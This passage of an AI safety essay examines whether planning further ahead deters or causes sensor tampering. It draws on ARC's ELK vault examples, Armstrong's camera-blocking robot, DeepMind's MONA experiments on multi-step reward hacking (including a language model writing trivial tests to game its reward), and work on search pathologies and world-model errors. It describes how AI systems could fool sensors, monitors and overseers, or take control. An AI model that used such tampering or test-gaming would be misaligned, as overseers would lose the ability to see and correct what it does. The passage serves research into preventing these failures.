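Owners could also try to make a deception more likely to be exposed. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* proposes leaving some sensors out of the planner's score. The planner then has a reason to fool the scored sensors but not the others. If the predicted readings of the two groups do not match, the owners have evidence that the plan involves tampering.

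The owners carry out the check against held-out sensors, so it does not rely on the planner's restraint. A planner whose score ignores these sensors gains nothing by fooling them, but they also don't deter it from fooling the others. If their readings can lead to a penalty or a shutdown, they affect the score, and the planner gains by fooling them too. Something similar happens if the owners reject every plan that fails the check and continue the search until one passes, because the search then selects for plans that satisfy both groups of sensors. Even without an incentive to fool the held-out sensors, the planner may find all the sensors and tamper with them, or fake their readings, as the proposal acknowledges.

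The Alignment Research Center raises a further problem for owners who show the additional readings to the people who train a reporter. The human simulator, the reporter that answers as a person would, can predict all the readings and what a person would conclude from all of them. It can do this even without an exact list of the sensors. It may infer which sensors exist from the owners' past behaviour, and if it is uncertain whether a sensor exists, it can predict what that sensor would show and answer as if the person had seen it.

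The owners might instead ask the predictor what a sensor would have shown if they had installed one in a certain place. But the predictor has learned only from sensors that existed. If it can distinguish the hypothetical sensor from those, it may respond as though something odd had happened to its data. And if the vault's AI tampers with every sensor it can find, an accurate answer would be the false reading that the sensor would have given after the tampering.

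In the most extreme case the post considers, no sensor would help. The AI has secretly built many tiny machines that take the objects in the room apart and replace them with copies. If a visitor breaks an egg, the machines make a cracking sound and produce a yolk. Because no later observation would expose this deception, a planner with an observation-based goal could look ahead indefinitely without finding a reason to avoid it.

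### Checking afterwards

The owners could also inspect without a visit at a fixed time, by asking a second AI to design an experiment that would show whether the sensor readings are false, such as building an X-ray machine to look for the diamond. If such experiments always worked, every deception would carry a lasting risk of exposure. But they fail if the first AI has also tampered with the instruments that record the result, or if the person meant to run the experiment sees something false or is incapacitated.

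An experiment meant to reveal tampering can also do the tampering, since a second AI that wants to show that something is wrong could corrupt working sensors and present the result as evidence. The owners might guard against this by trusting only short experiments, on the assumption that revealing an existing deception takes fewer steps than creating a new one. The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample in which an AI can spend 10N + 100 steps on tampering so that it takes N steps to undo. A simple deception of 200 steps then takes only 10 steps to reveal, but one of 2,600 steps takes 250, which is more than the 200 needed to tamper from scratch. The owners would therefore not trust an experiment long enough to reveal the larger deception, and the most heavily corrupted vault would look safer than one with a simple photograph.

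These difficulties can also occur together. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited solutions, required a new method to work in a world with all the known problems at once, or to come with an argument that some of them are impossible or inconsistent with one another. This demanding standard suits a search for methods that never fail, but an ordinary vault may have none of these problems.

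### Making tampering harder than the task

A more practical approach is to make the sensors so robust that fooling them costs more than doing the job. In the vault, this would mean raising the price of covering the camera until the honest plan wins. In its post on the Fermat test, Alignment Research Center gives several reasons for optimism:

- The owners can install many overlapping sensors and pay people to look for weaknesses, with help from other AI systems.
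- They do not have to prove that tampering occurred. They only have to decide whether a record of actions and observations could be the result of tampering, and they can reject anything doubtful.
- Many of the most worrying plans involve building another AI to do the tampering, and supervisors can watch for signs of that.

The post adds that a human rebellion which succeeded without leaving any trace is hard to imagine in the modern world.

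One commenter on the post proposed a cryptographic defence for the vault. A tag inside the diamond would hold a secret and use a laser to prove continually that it still had the secret, without revealing it. To fake the picture, a thief or a tampering AI would have only the time between two camera frames to steal the diamond and extract the secret, or to reroute the signal. The reply was that such methods might protect sensors even against attackers far more capable than people. But the tagging is a weak point, and the owners would still need sensors to notice an attack in time for the tag to destroy its secret.

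The post has two objections to relying on robust sensors. The first is that if a reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre, an AI that seized the data centre could replace every record of how it did so, however good the cameras were. The second is that the most capable AI systems would still favour tampering and would refrain only because the defenders were physically stronger. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset that balance.

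Each improvement to the sensors makes tampering harder, and a planner that can't manage it does the intended task instead. To an observer, it looks the same as a planner whose goal is about the diamond itself. The Alignment Research Center warns that repeated improvements can produce AI systems that work well for a long time and then abruptly take control away from people.

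## Longer horizons and tampering that takes several steps

Looking further ahead can lead to tampering as well as deter it. In the vault example, covering the camera took one action and raised the score at once. Other forms of tampering need preparation that earns nothing at first, such as moving an obstacle into place or building a device. If a planner simulates only a few steps, the simulation ends before the reward, so the planner has no reason to begin. A planner that simulates more steps may predict the reward and start preparing.

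### A robot, some blocks and a camera

*A toy model of the control problem* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a robot that pushes six blocks around a grid with a hole in one corner. Its designers want it to push one block into the hole and stop. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole, and a simple controller switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block there.

The robot can earn 1 point at the end of the task and loses a tiny amount for each step. One block in the hole earns the point with probability 0.99, two with probability 0.9999, and six with probability 0.999999999999. If the loss per step is small enough, the robot does best by putting all six blocks in the hole, which it can do only if the camera doesn't see the first five. It therefore pushes one block in front of the camera, puts the other five in the hole, and then pushes in the block that was hiding them.

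The robot can plan this only if its world model includes the camera and the controller's reaction. With a less complete model, it pushes a block straight in and the controller switches it off. Accurate prediction makes tampering possible here, although the argument from foresight relies on it to prevent tampering. Armstrong adds that a robot without any world model could still learn the trick by trial and error.

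Armstrong later programmed a simplified version, described in *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*. The program calculates the value of every action in every position through repeated updates, and each update adds one step to the robot's planning depth.

| Planning depth | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moves at random |
| 3 | Crashes itself quickly, to limit its losses |
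| 6 | Pushes one box into the hole, and the controller switches it off |
| 17 | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes |
| 20 | Blocks the camera and pushes in all the boxes |

The robot has the same goal at every planning depth. When it plans 6 to 16 steps ahead, it does what its designers want only because it can't yet find the plan that gets more reward.

The result also depends on how much reward the extra blocks add. In the original model, a second block adds only 0.0099 to the expected reward. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, ten extra steps would lose more than the second block adds. A commenter tried to get the agent in an earlier online version, *DQN agent in toy control problem*, to deceive the camera, but found that the intended behaviour was optimal under that version's rules.

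Another commenter suggested that the controller should also switch the robot off when something blocks the camera's view. That would stop this trick, but designers can add such a rule only for tricks they have thought of.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for a way to prevent tricks that designers have not thought of. Their paper, *MONA*, distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, an undesired action gets a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy gets a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that total but not sufficient alone. For example, blocking the camera gains the robot nothing unless it then pushes in more blocks.

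Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the rewards that follow it. For the action at step i, it aims to maximise

r(i) + E[ γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T) ]

where r(i) is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and γ is the discount applied for each step of delay. The later terms can make it worthwhile to prepare a hack. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the whole expression with

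r_I(i) + r_A(i)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's approval, a judgment of how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task. The optimisation horizon, the number of later steps whose rewards reinforce an action, is as short as possible, and the overseer supplies the foresight. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's ratings, or a team that spends weeks on the question. The overseer has to predict an action's results rather than wait to see them, because multi-step hacking returned in an experiment that based approval on outcomes.

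Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about which quantities each kind of training gives an agent a reason to influence. In their diagram, an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the second. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that quantity, to something that counts towards the agent's score for that action.

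- In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on. Each state affects a reward that counts, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward.
- In MONA, the action still affects all the later states, but their rewards don't count towards the score for this action. The agent has a control incentive only over the state that the action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

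Suppose a vault's AI could spend Monday building a false wall that would give a perfect picture on Tuesday. Under MONA, Tuesday's picture does not reinforce Monday's work, so the AI would build the wall only if the work itself looked good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, under MONA, an agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its present action, whether or not the action is good.

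### The camera experiment

The method was tested in Camera Dropbox, a grid world based on Armstrong's model. The four-by-four grid contains two boxes and has a hole in its bottom left corner. A camera points along the bottom row, and the episode ends when it detects a box entering the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 at each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, but it can push in both if it blocks the camera first.

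Two boxes add 2 points and even 50 steps subtract only 0.5, so the hack scores at least 1.5. The intended behaviour scores less than 1.

The agent chooses its actions by tabular value iteration, which works out the value of each position from the values of the positions one step later. If the program repeats this M times, the agent takes account of M steps, so M sets the planning depth, the counted span and the optimisation horizon at once. The calculation uses the true rules of the grid, so the world model is perfect at every M. The reward for boxes also stays the same, which makes the experiment an unusually clean test of the effect of longer foresight.

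The method is MONA when M = 1 and ordinary reinforcement learning when M = 50. To set the approval, Farquhar and colleagues calculated how good each position is for an agent that pushes in one box and stops. They then added random noise to imitate overseers who judge less well.

As the horizon grows, the agent's behaviour passes through three regions: it fails to do the task, then pushes in one box as intended, then blocks the camera and pushes in both. The approval affects where these regions begin:

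- With perfect approval, the agent does the task properly even at a horizon of 1, and becomes more likely to block the camera as the horizon grows.
- With noisy approval, it needs a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon was long enough for the task and too short for the hack.
- With no approval, it also needs a longer horizon to do the task, but it hacks less than with very noisy approval.

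Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the agent needs 6 steps to push in one box, and 17 to block the camera and push in both. Without approval, an agent that looks 5 steps ahead expects to lose 0.05 whatever it does, so it has no reason to approach a box. If it looks 6 steps ahead, it finds the one-box plan, worth 0.94, and if it looks 17 steps ahead, it finds the camera-blocking plan, worth 1.83. Accurate approval ranks a position 5 steps from success above one 6 steps away, which gives the short-sighted agent a reason to move closer. But the two positions may differ in value by only about 0.01, which a little noise can hide.

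How safe a given horizon is depends on how much longer the hack takes than the task. In a variant with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, depending on the setup. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it began to hack. On a larger grid, both the task and the hack took longer, but the overall pattern was the same. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how long the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

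The agent in Camera Dropbox has a different kind of goal from the SmartVault's planner. Its reward counts real boxes in a real hole, so its goal is about the world, although it is the wrong goal. It blocks the camera because the camera would otherwise stop it, much as the vault's planner jams the door against an inspector. Nothing later punishes the agent for blocking the camera, so looking further ahead could only make blocking more attractive. The experiment shows that foresight can lead to tampering, but it doesn't test whether the prospect of a later loss would prevent it.

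Both effects can occur in one situation. In the vault example, guarding earns 0.8 a step and a photograph earns 1, but now putting up the photograph takes three steps that earn nothing. A single inspection at step 20 takes an average of 5 points from a planner that has tampered. Over a horizon of H steps, the planner expects 0.8H from guarding. It expects H − 3 from tampering if it doesn't look as far as the inspection, and H − 8 if it does. The planner therefore guards the diamond if it looks fewer than 15 steps ahead, tampers from 16 to 19, guards again from 20 to 39, and tampers beyond 40. An experiment would make foresight seem dangerous if it compared only 10 steps with 18, and protective if it compared only 18 with 30.

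### Neural networks and a follow-up

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the camera experiment with a neural network trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Over ten trials of each method, ordinary training led on average to the hack and MONA to the intended behaviour. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data that the team released:

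| Training | Blocks the camera and hacks | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures confirm what the original runs found, but they are not a new full-scale replication. Heath's own runs replaced the perfect approval with learned approval. One model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the difference was the reward. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Because it had hardly learned to push boxes, it had little chance to learn to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

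In another run, Farquhar and colleagues took a network that always hacked and trained it with MONA. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new network needed. MONA therefore stops rewarding a hack that the agent already knows, as well as keeping an agent from discovering one.

### Tests that are easy to pass

The same team trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests for the program, and a fixed copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The model then wrote the program and earned reward according to how many of its own tests the program passed.

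With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The two methods used the same ratings and differed only in whether the program's reward also reinforced the way the model had written the tests. In another experiment, where a model assessed fictional loan applications, ordinary training again produced a multi-step hack and MONA did not.

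On the AXRP podcast, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner answered that the rating model probably also gave slightly higher ratings to thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had rated both kinds equally, training would not have pushed the model either way. Filan concluded that the result would then depend on what the model already tended to do.

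Lindner thought real overseers would resemble the rating model. The preparation for a hack usually looks odd, and a person who doesn't understand its purpose will still tend to rate it below a sensible step. This is plausible for blocking a camera, but an overseer would have to be more perceptive to spot preparation that looks like ordinary work.

*MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the same team, confirms that the results depend on the starting model. In early versions of the test-writing task, the model was so unlikely to cheat that both methods produced safe behaviour.

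### Limits of the method

MONA does not address hacks that need only one step. Some models in the programming experiment wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A penalty on long programs removed the advantage of doing this. In the vault, where one action puts up the photograph and raises the score from 0.8 to 1, MONA prevents tampering only if the overseer's approval for guarding is more than 0.2 points higher than for putting up the photograph.

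Farquhar and colleagues regard single-step hacks as the easier problem, because an agent has fewer ways to mislead its overseer in one step and is less likely to reach a situation that people don't understand. But this depends on the designers defining each step to be too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it, which may be difficult with a very capable system.

MONA may also make an agent less capable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer who approved only of moves that made sense at the time would probably have discouraged that move. An agent trained with MONA can still do better than one that imitates an expert. If the approval equals the value an expert would go on to achieve from each position, a perfectly trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert.

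If the approval is instead the value that the best possible agent would achieve, MONA finds a strategy that is optimal for the reward the agent receives. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer who valued each position by the highest reward obtainable from it would approve of blocking the camera, and the MONA agent would block it. The agent behaved well in the experiment because the approval came from a strategy that pushes in one box. Approval can therefore make the agent safe only if the overseer wants something better than a high reward.

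An intermediate version of MONA counts the rewards of the next M steps and adds approval for the position reached at the end. Longer horizons generally bring better performance and more hacking, but Farquhar and colleagues give an example where an agent that looks two steps ahead gets less reward than one that looks one step ahead. An agent can also carry out a hack that takes more steps than its horizon covers if the preparation happens to be rewarded for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than an agent searching for hacks, but it means they can't prove that a short horizon rules hacks out.

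The team intended MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could usually notice and correct.

### The case against myopic training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training, which rewards each action without regard to later rewards, would be much more demanding and bring no clear gain in safety. It is demanding because somebody has to predict the value of every action in advance. AlphaGo's developers could train it in the ordinary way with only a rule for who had won, whereas myopic training would have required them to judge every move.

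Ngo also doubted that myopic training would make an agent think less about the future. Let A(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s. Ordinary training would favour the same behaviour if its reward were

R = A(s, a) − γ · max A(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. If the approval accurately reflects long-term usefulness, an agent trained either way benefits from working out long-term consequences.

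This doesn't contradict the results for MONA. Ngo compares approval with a reward constructed to match it, whereas Farquhar and colleagues gave both kinds of agent the same imperfect reward and changed only the horizon. The short horizon made a difference because their overseers didn't recognise the value of preparing a hack. An overseer who predicted the later reward and approved of actions that led to it would restore the incentive that the short horizon had removed.

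The same could happen if the agent's future work would mislead the overseer. Ngo imagines an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue, finds the imagined propaganda persuasive, and approves. An overseer who can't imagine the book in that much detail may not be persuaded, but then can't reward other plans that depend on such details. For example, an overseer has to predict a rocket's design closely to approve the right bolts months before anyone needs them.

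Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, agreed that approval is harder to give and that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking. But he argued that errors in approval are less dangerous than errors in reward. A small mistake in a reward can make a disastrous strategy score highest, whereas a mistaken approval function encourages such a strategy only if the overseer approves of the steps that lead to it. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, which a person judging each turn of the boat would not have approved.

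Shah granted that a person who gave the rewards would probably have prevented this too, but thought that people are better at approving actions than at setting rewards. Ngo replied that a careful overseer could notice during ordinary training any bad behaviour that an overseer can notice during myopic training. The two eventually traced their disagreement to how overseers judge actions. If overseers can judge actions only by predicting their consequences, they can make the same mistakes that an ordinary reward would contain. Shah thought that an overseer more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems, could judge actions in other ways.

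The MONA experiments offered little evidence either way when Filan raised the example of the novel. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a fixed calculation, so the agent had no one to persuade. Lindner had said earlier in the interview that a superhuman system might find ways to make a bad plan look good. But he expected that, by default, the plans it discovered would look worse than plans people understand. That expectation is most doubtful for the systems MONA is meant for, since they would also be the most persuasive.

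A reader commenting on a post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah raised a simpler version of the problem, in which an agent that uses a computer might learn to please its judge without getting anything done. Shah thought a fairly weak agent would be inefficient rather than useless. If the judge mistakenly approved of clicking "Menu" when the agent should be booking a table, it could approve of going back at the next step. Shah would also let the judge see the immediate result of each click, which should prevent many such mistakes.

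### Planning that training does not reward

In Camera Dropbox, the optimisation horizon and the planning depth were the same number. In a language model they can differ greatly. A model that learns to predict one word at a time can still write a coherent paragraph, and a model trained with MONA can plan far ahead when it runs. It may even need to plan ahead, because predicting which actions will be useful next month helps it choose actions its overseer will approve of today.

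Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that such a model might reason about its own goals and take a single action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. MONA does not reward this. But the training that makes a model good at its work might also favour models inclined to do it, and a model's goals may differ from the reward that trained it.

A vault AI trained on daily approval could thus learn to simulate a month of events to plan its honest work. If it had come to value the camera's picture, it could use the same simulations to plan a fake photograph that took several weeks to prepare, even though no reward had ever reinforced such a plan. An AI that had come to value the diamond instead could use them to see that blocking the camera would let a thief in. A short optimisation horizon removes one source of pressure towards valuing the picture, but it doesn't ensure that the AI values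 the diamond or limit how far ahead it can plan.

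## Prediction errors that grow with planning depth

The agent in Camera Dropbox planned with the exact rules of its grid, so its predictions were always right. A planner in a real vault would have to learn its world model from data. The fourth premise of the argument from foresight is that this model predicts the harm from tampering, which may come long after the tampering. Looking far ahead can mislead a planner even in chess, where the rules are exact, because no program can search every line of play to the end of the game.

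### The horizon effect

A chess program that searches to a fixed depth rates the positions where it stops using an evaluation function, which mostly counts the pieces on each side. Events beyond that depth affect its choice only if the evaluation function detects them in advance. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called the resulting mistakes the horizon effect.

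In an example from Berliner's *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop, and White cannot prevent it. The program playing White searches three half-moves (single turns by either player) ahead. It finds that if the bishop retreats at once, a black pawn advances and traps it. But White can first push a pawn that Black has to capture, and retreat the bishop on the third half-move. The search ends there with the bishop still on the board, so the program rates this line as the loss of one pawn and plays it. On White's next turn the bishop is in danger again, and the program gives up a rook for a less valuable bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a large advantage into a hopeless position.

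Most chess programs add a quiescence search, which follows captures beyond the normal depth until the position is quiet. Without it, a program might stop searching just after its queen takes a rook and miss that the opponent will take the queen. Quiescence search doesn't help when a pawn move traps a bishop, because that move is not a capture. The designers have to list in advance the kinds of event that mean a position is not quiet.

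Searching deeper solves any particular position of this kind. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) describes one in which Black could win by letting a rook be captured. Many programs of the early 1980s sacrificed four pawns to postpone losing the rook, and only drew. A modern program finds the win in a second or two. But a deeper search also has a horizon. Some early programs checked their chosen line two half-moves further, which exposed threats that were one move away but missed those that took two.

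The same thing could happen in the vault. Suppose the photograph is up, the diamond is gone, and an inspector who is certain to notice is due in four days. The planner will lose 10 points when it is exposed. It can postpone the visit by three days any number of times, losing 2 points each time, but it can't cancel the visit. A planner that simulates five days will postpone, because the visit then falls on day 7, beyond the days it simulates. Three days later the visit is four days away again, so it postpones again. After five postponements it has lost 10 points and still faces the inspection. The planner would predict no gain from delay only if it simulated at least 16 days, or at least 61 if it lost 0.5 points per postponement instead of 2.

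### When deeper search chooses worse moves

The horizon effect makes a search of limited depth unreliable, and searching deeper can make its choices worse. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that on an infinite class of game trees, the choices become no better than random as the search gets deeper, unless it reaches the end of the game.

The simplest of these trees gives each player two moves at every turn. If the player to move is winning, one move keeps the win and the other throws it away. If the player is losing, both moves lose. Suppose an evaluation function labels each position a win or a loss and is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The program assumes that each player picks the move with the better label and chooses at random when the labels are equal. Its chance of finding the winning move is then:

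| Half-moves searched | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice | 80% | 74% | 64% | 57% | 53% | 51% |

When the program searches two half-moves ahead, it labels the good move a "win" only if it correctly labels both of the opponent's replies, which happens 64 per cent of the time. Each further level combines more labels that may be wrong. By ten half-moves, the two moves get the same label about three times in four, so the program usually chooses between them at random.

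This pathology is mostly absent from real games. Kaindl, in *Minimaxing* (1988), reports a tournament between versions of the chess program Belle that differed only in search depth. The version that searched three half-moves was rated 1091 and the one that searched eight was rated 2320, a gain of about 250 points per extra half-move. Kaindl argues that Nau's result requires neighbouring positions to be unrelated, either in their true values or in the evaluation function's errors. A chess move changes only a little of the board, and a player who is far ahead in material usually stays ahead after one bad move. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) describes an experiment in which the pathology also disappeared once the program could recognise wins at various depths instead of only at the bottom of the tree.

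Kaindl concluded that pathology does not occur in practice, but later work found exceptions. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle where looking further ahead led to worse decisions. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises the conditions this research identified: many moves to choose from, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function with few distinct values.

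Nguyen and Ramanujan tested a newer search method, which concentrates on promising moves and averages the results beneath them. They generated 500 artificial games for each setting and let the search examine between 10 and 100,000 positions. When every inferior move turned a win into a loss, more search led to worse choices in every setting they tested. The effect almost vanished when half of the inferior moves did so. In 40 to 50 per cent of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine-tenths of the inferior moves changed the outcome, but they did not test whether more search leads to worse choices in chess.

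Looking further ahead is more likely to worsen decisions when some information is hidden. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) reports that a Pokémon-playing program made worse decisions throughout the game when it looked too many turns ahead. For every extra turn, the program had to guess the opponent's choice, the hidden properties of the opponent's Pokémon and the outcome of random events, and each guess depended on earlier ones. A vault's planner has a similar problem because it must predict what thieves and inspectors will do without seeing what they know.

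### Planning with a model learned from little data

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) study planners that estimate their world model from a limited number of observations. When such a planner chooses its policy (its rule for selecting actions), it discounts each reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. The researchers then judge the policy in the true environment using a fixed factor γₑ ≥ γ. Lowering γ therefore shortens the effective planning horizon without changing how the policy is judged.

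Suppose the planner knows the rewards and has seen the result of every action in every state n times. With probability at least 1 − δ, it falls short of the best possible policy by no more than

R(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] · √( ln(2·S·A·N / δ) / 2n )

where R is the largest reward for one step, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and N the number of policies that could be optimal at this γ, if the environment were allowed to behave in any way at all.

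The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The second term is the loss from errors in the model. It shrinks with more data but grows quickly with γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 2R/(1 − γ)² by 100. N also grows with γ. A planner that counts only the immediate reward has one best policy, barring ties, and errors in its predictions about later states cannot change it. A planner that looks far ahead can choose among almost all policies, some of which look good only because of chance patterns in the data.

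The bound is very loose. With 10 states, 2 actions and γ = γₑ = 0.99, it guarantees nothing useful at 95 per cent confidence until the planner has seen each action in each state well over 100,000 times. The evidence that shorter spans help at realistic sample sizes comes from the experiments.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of that size. For each, they built models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, and repeated this 1,000 times. They judged every policy with γₑ = 0.99, a span of about 100 steps. The best γ for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a span of less than three steps, and rose as the data increased.

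Another experiment varied planning depth directly on a standard test problem called RockSample. The planner had the exact rules but had to estimate the value of its actions from a limited number of simulated runs. An intermediate depth scored best with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 runs, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

These results partly support the argument from foresight, because a planner with more data can usefully look further ahead. But while data are scarce, a developer who tunes the planner for performance may have it look only a short way ahead, and then the inspection on day 30 hardly affects the planner's choices. The kind of data also matters. A vault that has guarded its diamond honestly for a thousand nights has plenty of data about its locks but none about how an inspector reacts to a photograph.

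### Errors in learned world models

Most neural-network world models predict one step at a time and use each prediction as the input for the next, so an early error affects every later prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough formula for the largest possible error after H steps, ε·L^H / (L − 1), where ε is the largest error in a single step and L is the factor by which each step can magnify an existing error. If a model misplaces a robot's hand by at most 1 millimetre per step and L is 1.1, the error by this formula could reach about 26 millimetres after 10 steps and 1.2 metres after 50. If L is below 1, old errors fade and long predictions can remain accurate.

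*HaM-World* (2026) measured how this affects planning by keeping a trained world model fixed and changing only the number of steps that the planner simulated. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, the score on one task was still higher than at the usual 6, but the scores on the other three were between 8.8 and 85.8 per cent lower. The extra depth lowered those three scores even though the planner replanned after every real observation and so never carried out a whole 20-step plan.

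How many steps ahead a learned model can usefully simulate depends on its design. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), systems trained on one-step predictions got clearly worse as the simulation grew from one step to five, while systems with a diffusion model, which predicts a whole sequence at once, maintained their performance up to 31 steps. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reduces the build-up of errors partly by using an ensemble of 100 models. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer simulations produced better policies across the whole range tested.

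A planner may also foresee a distant harm without predicting every step before it. For example, it can learn that inspectors come on the first of the month without predicting each camera frame until then. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this kind of abstraction among the remedies for accumulating errors, along with planning on several timescales and accounting for the model's uncertainty.

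Poor long-range prediction can also prevent tampering that takes several steps. Armstrong's robot needed a good enough model of the camera and the controller to plan its trick.

### Plans that the model overrates

Errors that cancel out on average can still bias a planner, because it picks the plan with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that when people choose the option with the highest estimate, they tend to have overestimated its value. If three options are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 100 options, it averages 2.5.

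The bias favours plans whose value is hard to predict. Suppose every honest plan for the vault is worth 80 points and every plan that involves tampering is worth 70, because of later harm. The world model's estimates are right on average for both kinds. Their errors have a standard deviation of 2 points for honest plans, which resemble its training data, and 10 for tampering plans, which do not. On average, the best-looking plans have these estimates:

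| Plans of each kind considered | Best honest estimate | Best tampering estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.7 | 78.5 |
| 10 | 83.1 | 85.4 |
| 100 | 85.0 | 95.1 |
| 1,000 | 86.5 | 102.4 |

A planner that considers three plans of each kind usually chooses an honest one. A planner that considers 100 of each usually tampers, expecting about 95 points but getting 70. Its goal counts the harm in full, but the search has picked a plan whose harm the model underestimates. If the errors for tampering plans also had a standard deviation of 2, the highest predicted score among 100 of them would be about 75, and the planner would choose an honest plan. The example assumes independent errors. If the model made the same error about every tampering plan, considering more of them would not increase the bias.

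Planners that use learned models have this problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that optimising a sequence of actions often produces sequences unlike the training data, where the model makes large errors. Its remedy is to train the model on the actual outcomes of plans the planner proposes. For a vault, this would mean trying out tampering or simulating it realistically. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested two common planning methods on published world models and found that both sometimes chose plans that exploited the model's errors. Restricting each action to the range found in the training data removed only some of these plans, because familiar actions can form an unfamiliar sequence.

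*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower in the true environment. It proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. For a weaker definition of exploitation, it derives a "safe horizon" within which a planner can avoid it. The same theory covers reward hacking, where the error is in the reward instead of the predictions.

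Designers can also make a planner subtract points for uncertainty. If the planner in the table subtracted three standard deviations from each estimate, the best of 100 honest plans would score 79 and the best tampering plan would score 65. The planner would leave the camera alone because tampering is unfamiliar, without foreseeing any particular harm. This protection weakens as the planner learns more about tampering.

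### Harms that a planner misses and harms that it ignores

A planner that hangs up the photograph may have failed to predict the harm, or it may have predicted the harm and given it no weight. The fourth premise fails only in the first case. In a ten-step version of the earlier vault example, guarding earns 0.8 points a step, the photograph earns 1, and the planner loses 10 points if the inspector notices the photograph during the single inspection.

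- One planner's world model gives the inspector a 5 per cent chance of noticing, when the true chance is 50 per cent. It values the photograph at 9.5 and guarding at 8, so it tampers, and on average it gets 5. With the right probability, it would guard the diamond.
- Another planner's score counts only the picture and includes no penalty. It correctly predicts the inspection and the theft, values the photograph at 10, and gets 10. Better predictions would change nothing.

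Yudkowsky's argument about beliefs and goals implies that training on prediction errors can correct a planner that failed to predict the harm, but not one that predicted it and ignored it.

Better prediction can even cause tampering. If the inspector had a 10 per cent chance of noticing the photograph but the world model put it at 50 per cent, the planner would value the photograph at 5 and guard the diamond. With the correct probability, it would value the photograph at 9 and hang it up. Whether greater accuracy deters a planner with such a goal depends on whether its old model understated or exaggerated the chance of being noticed.

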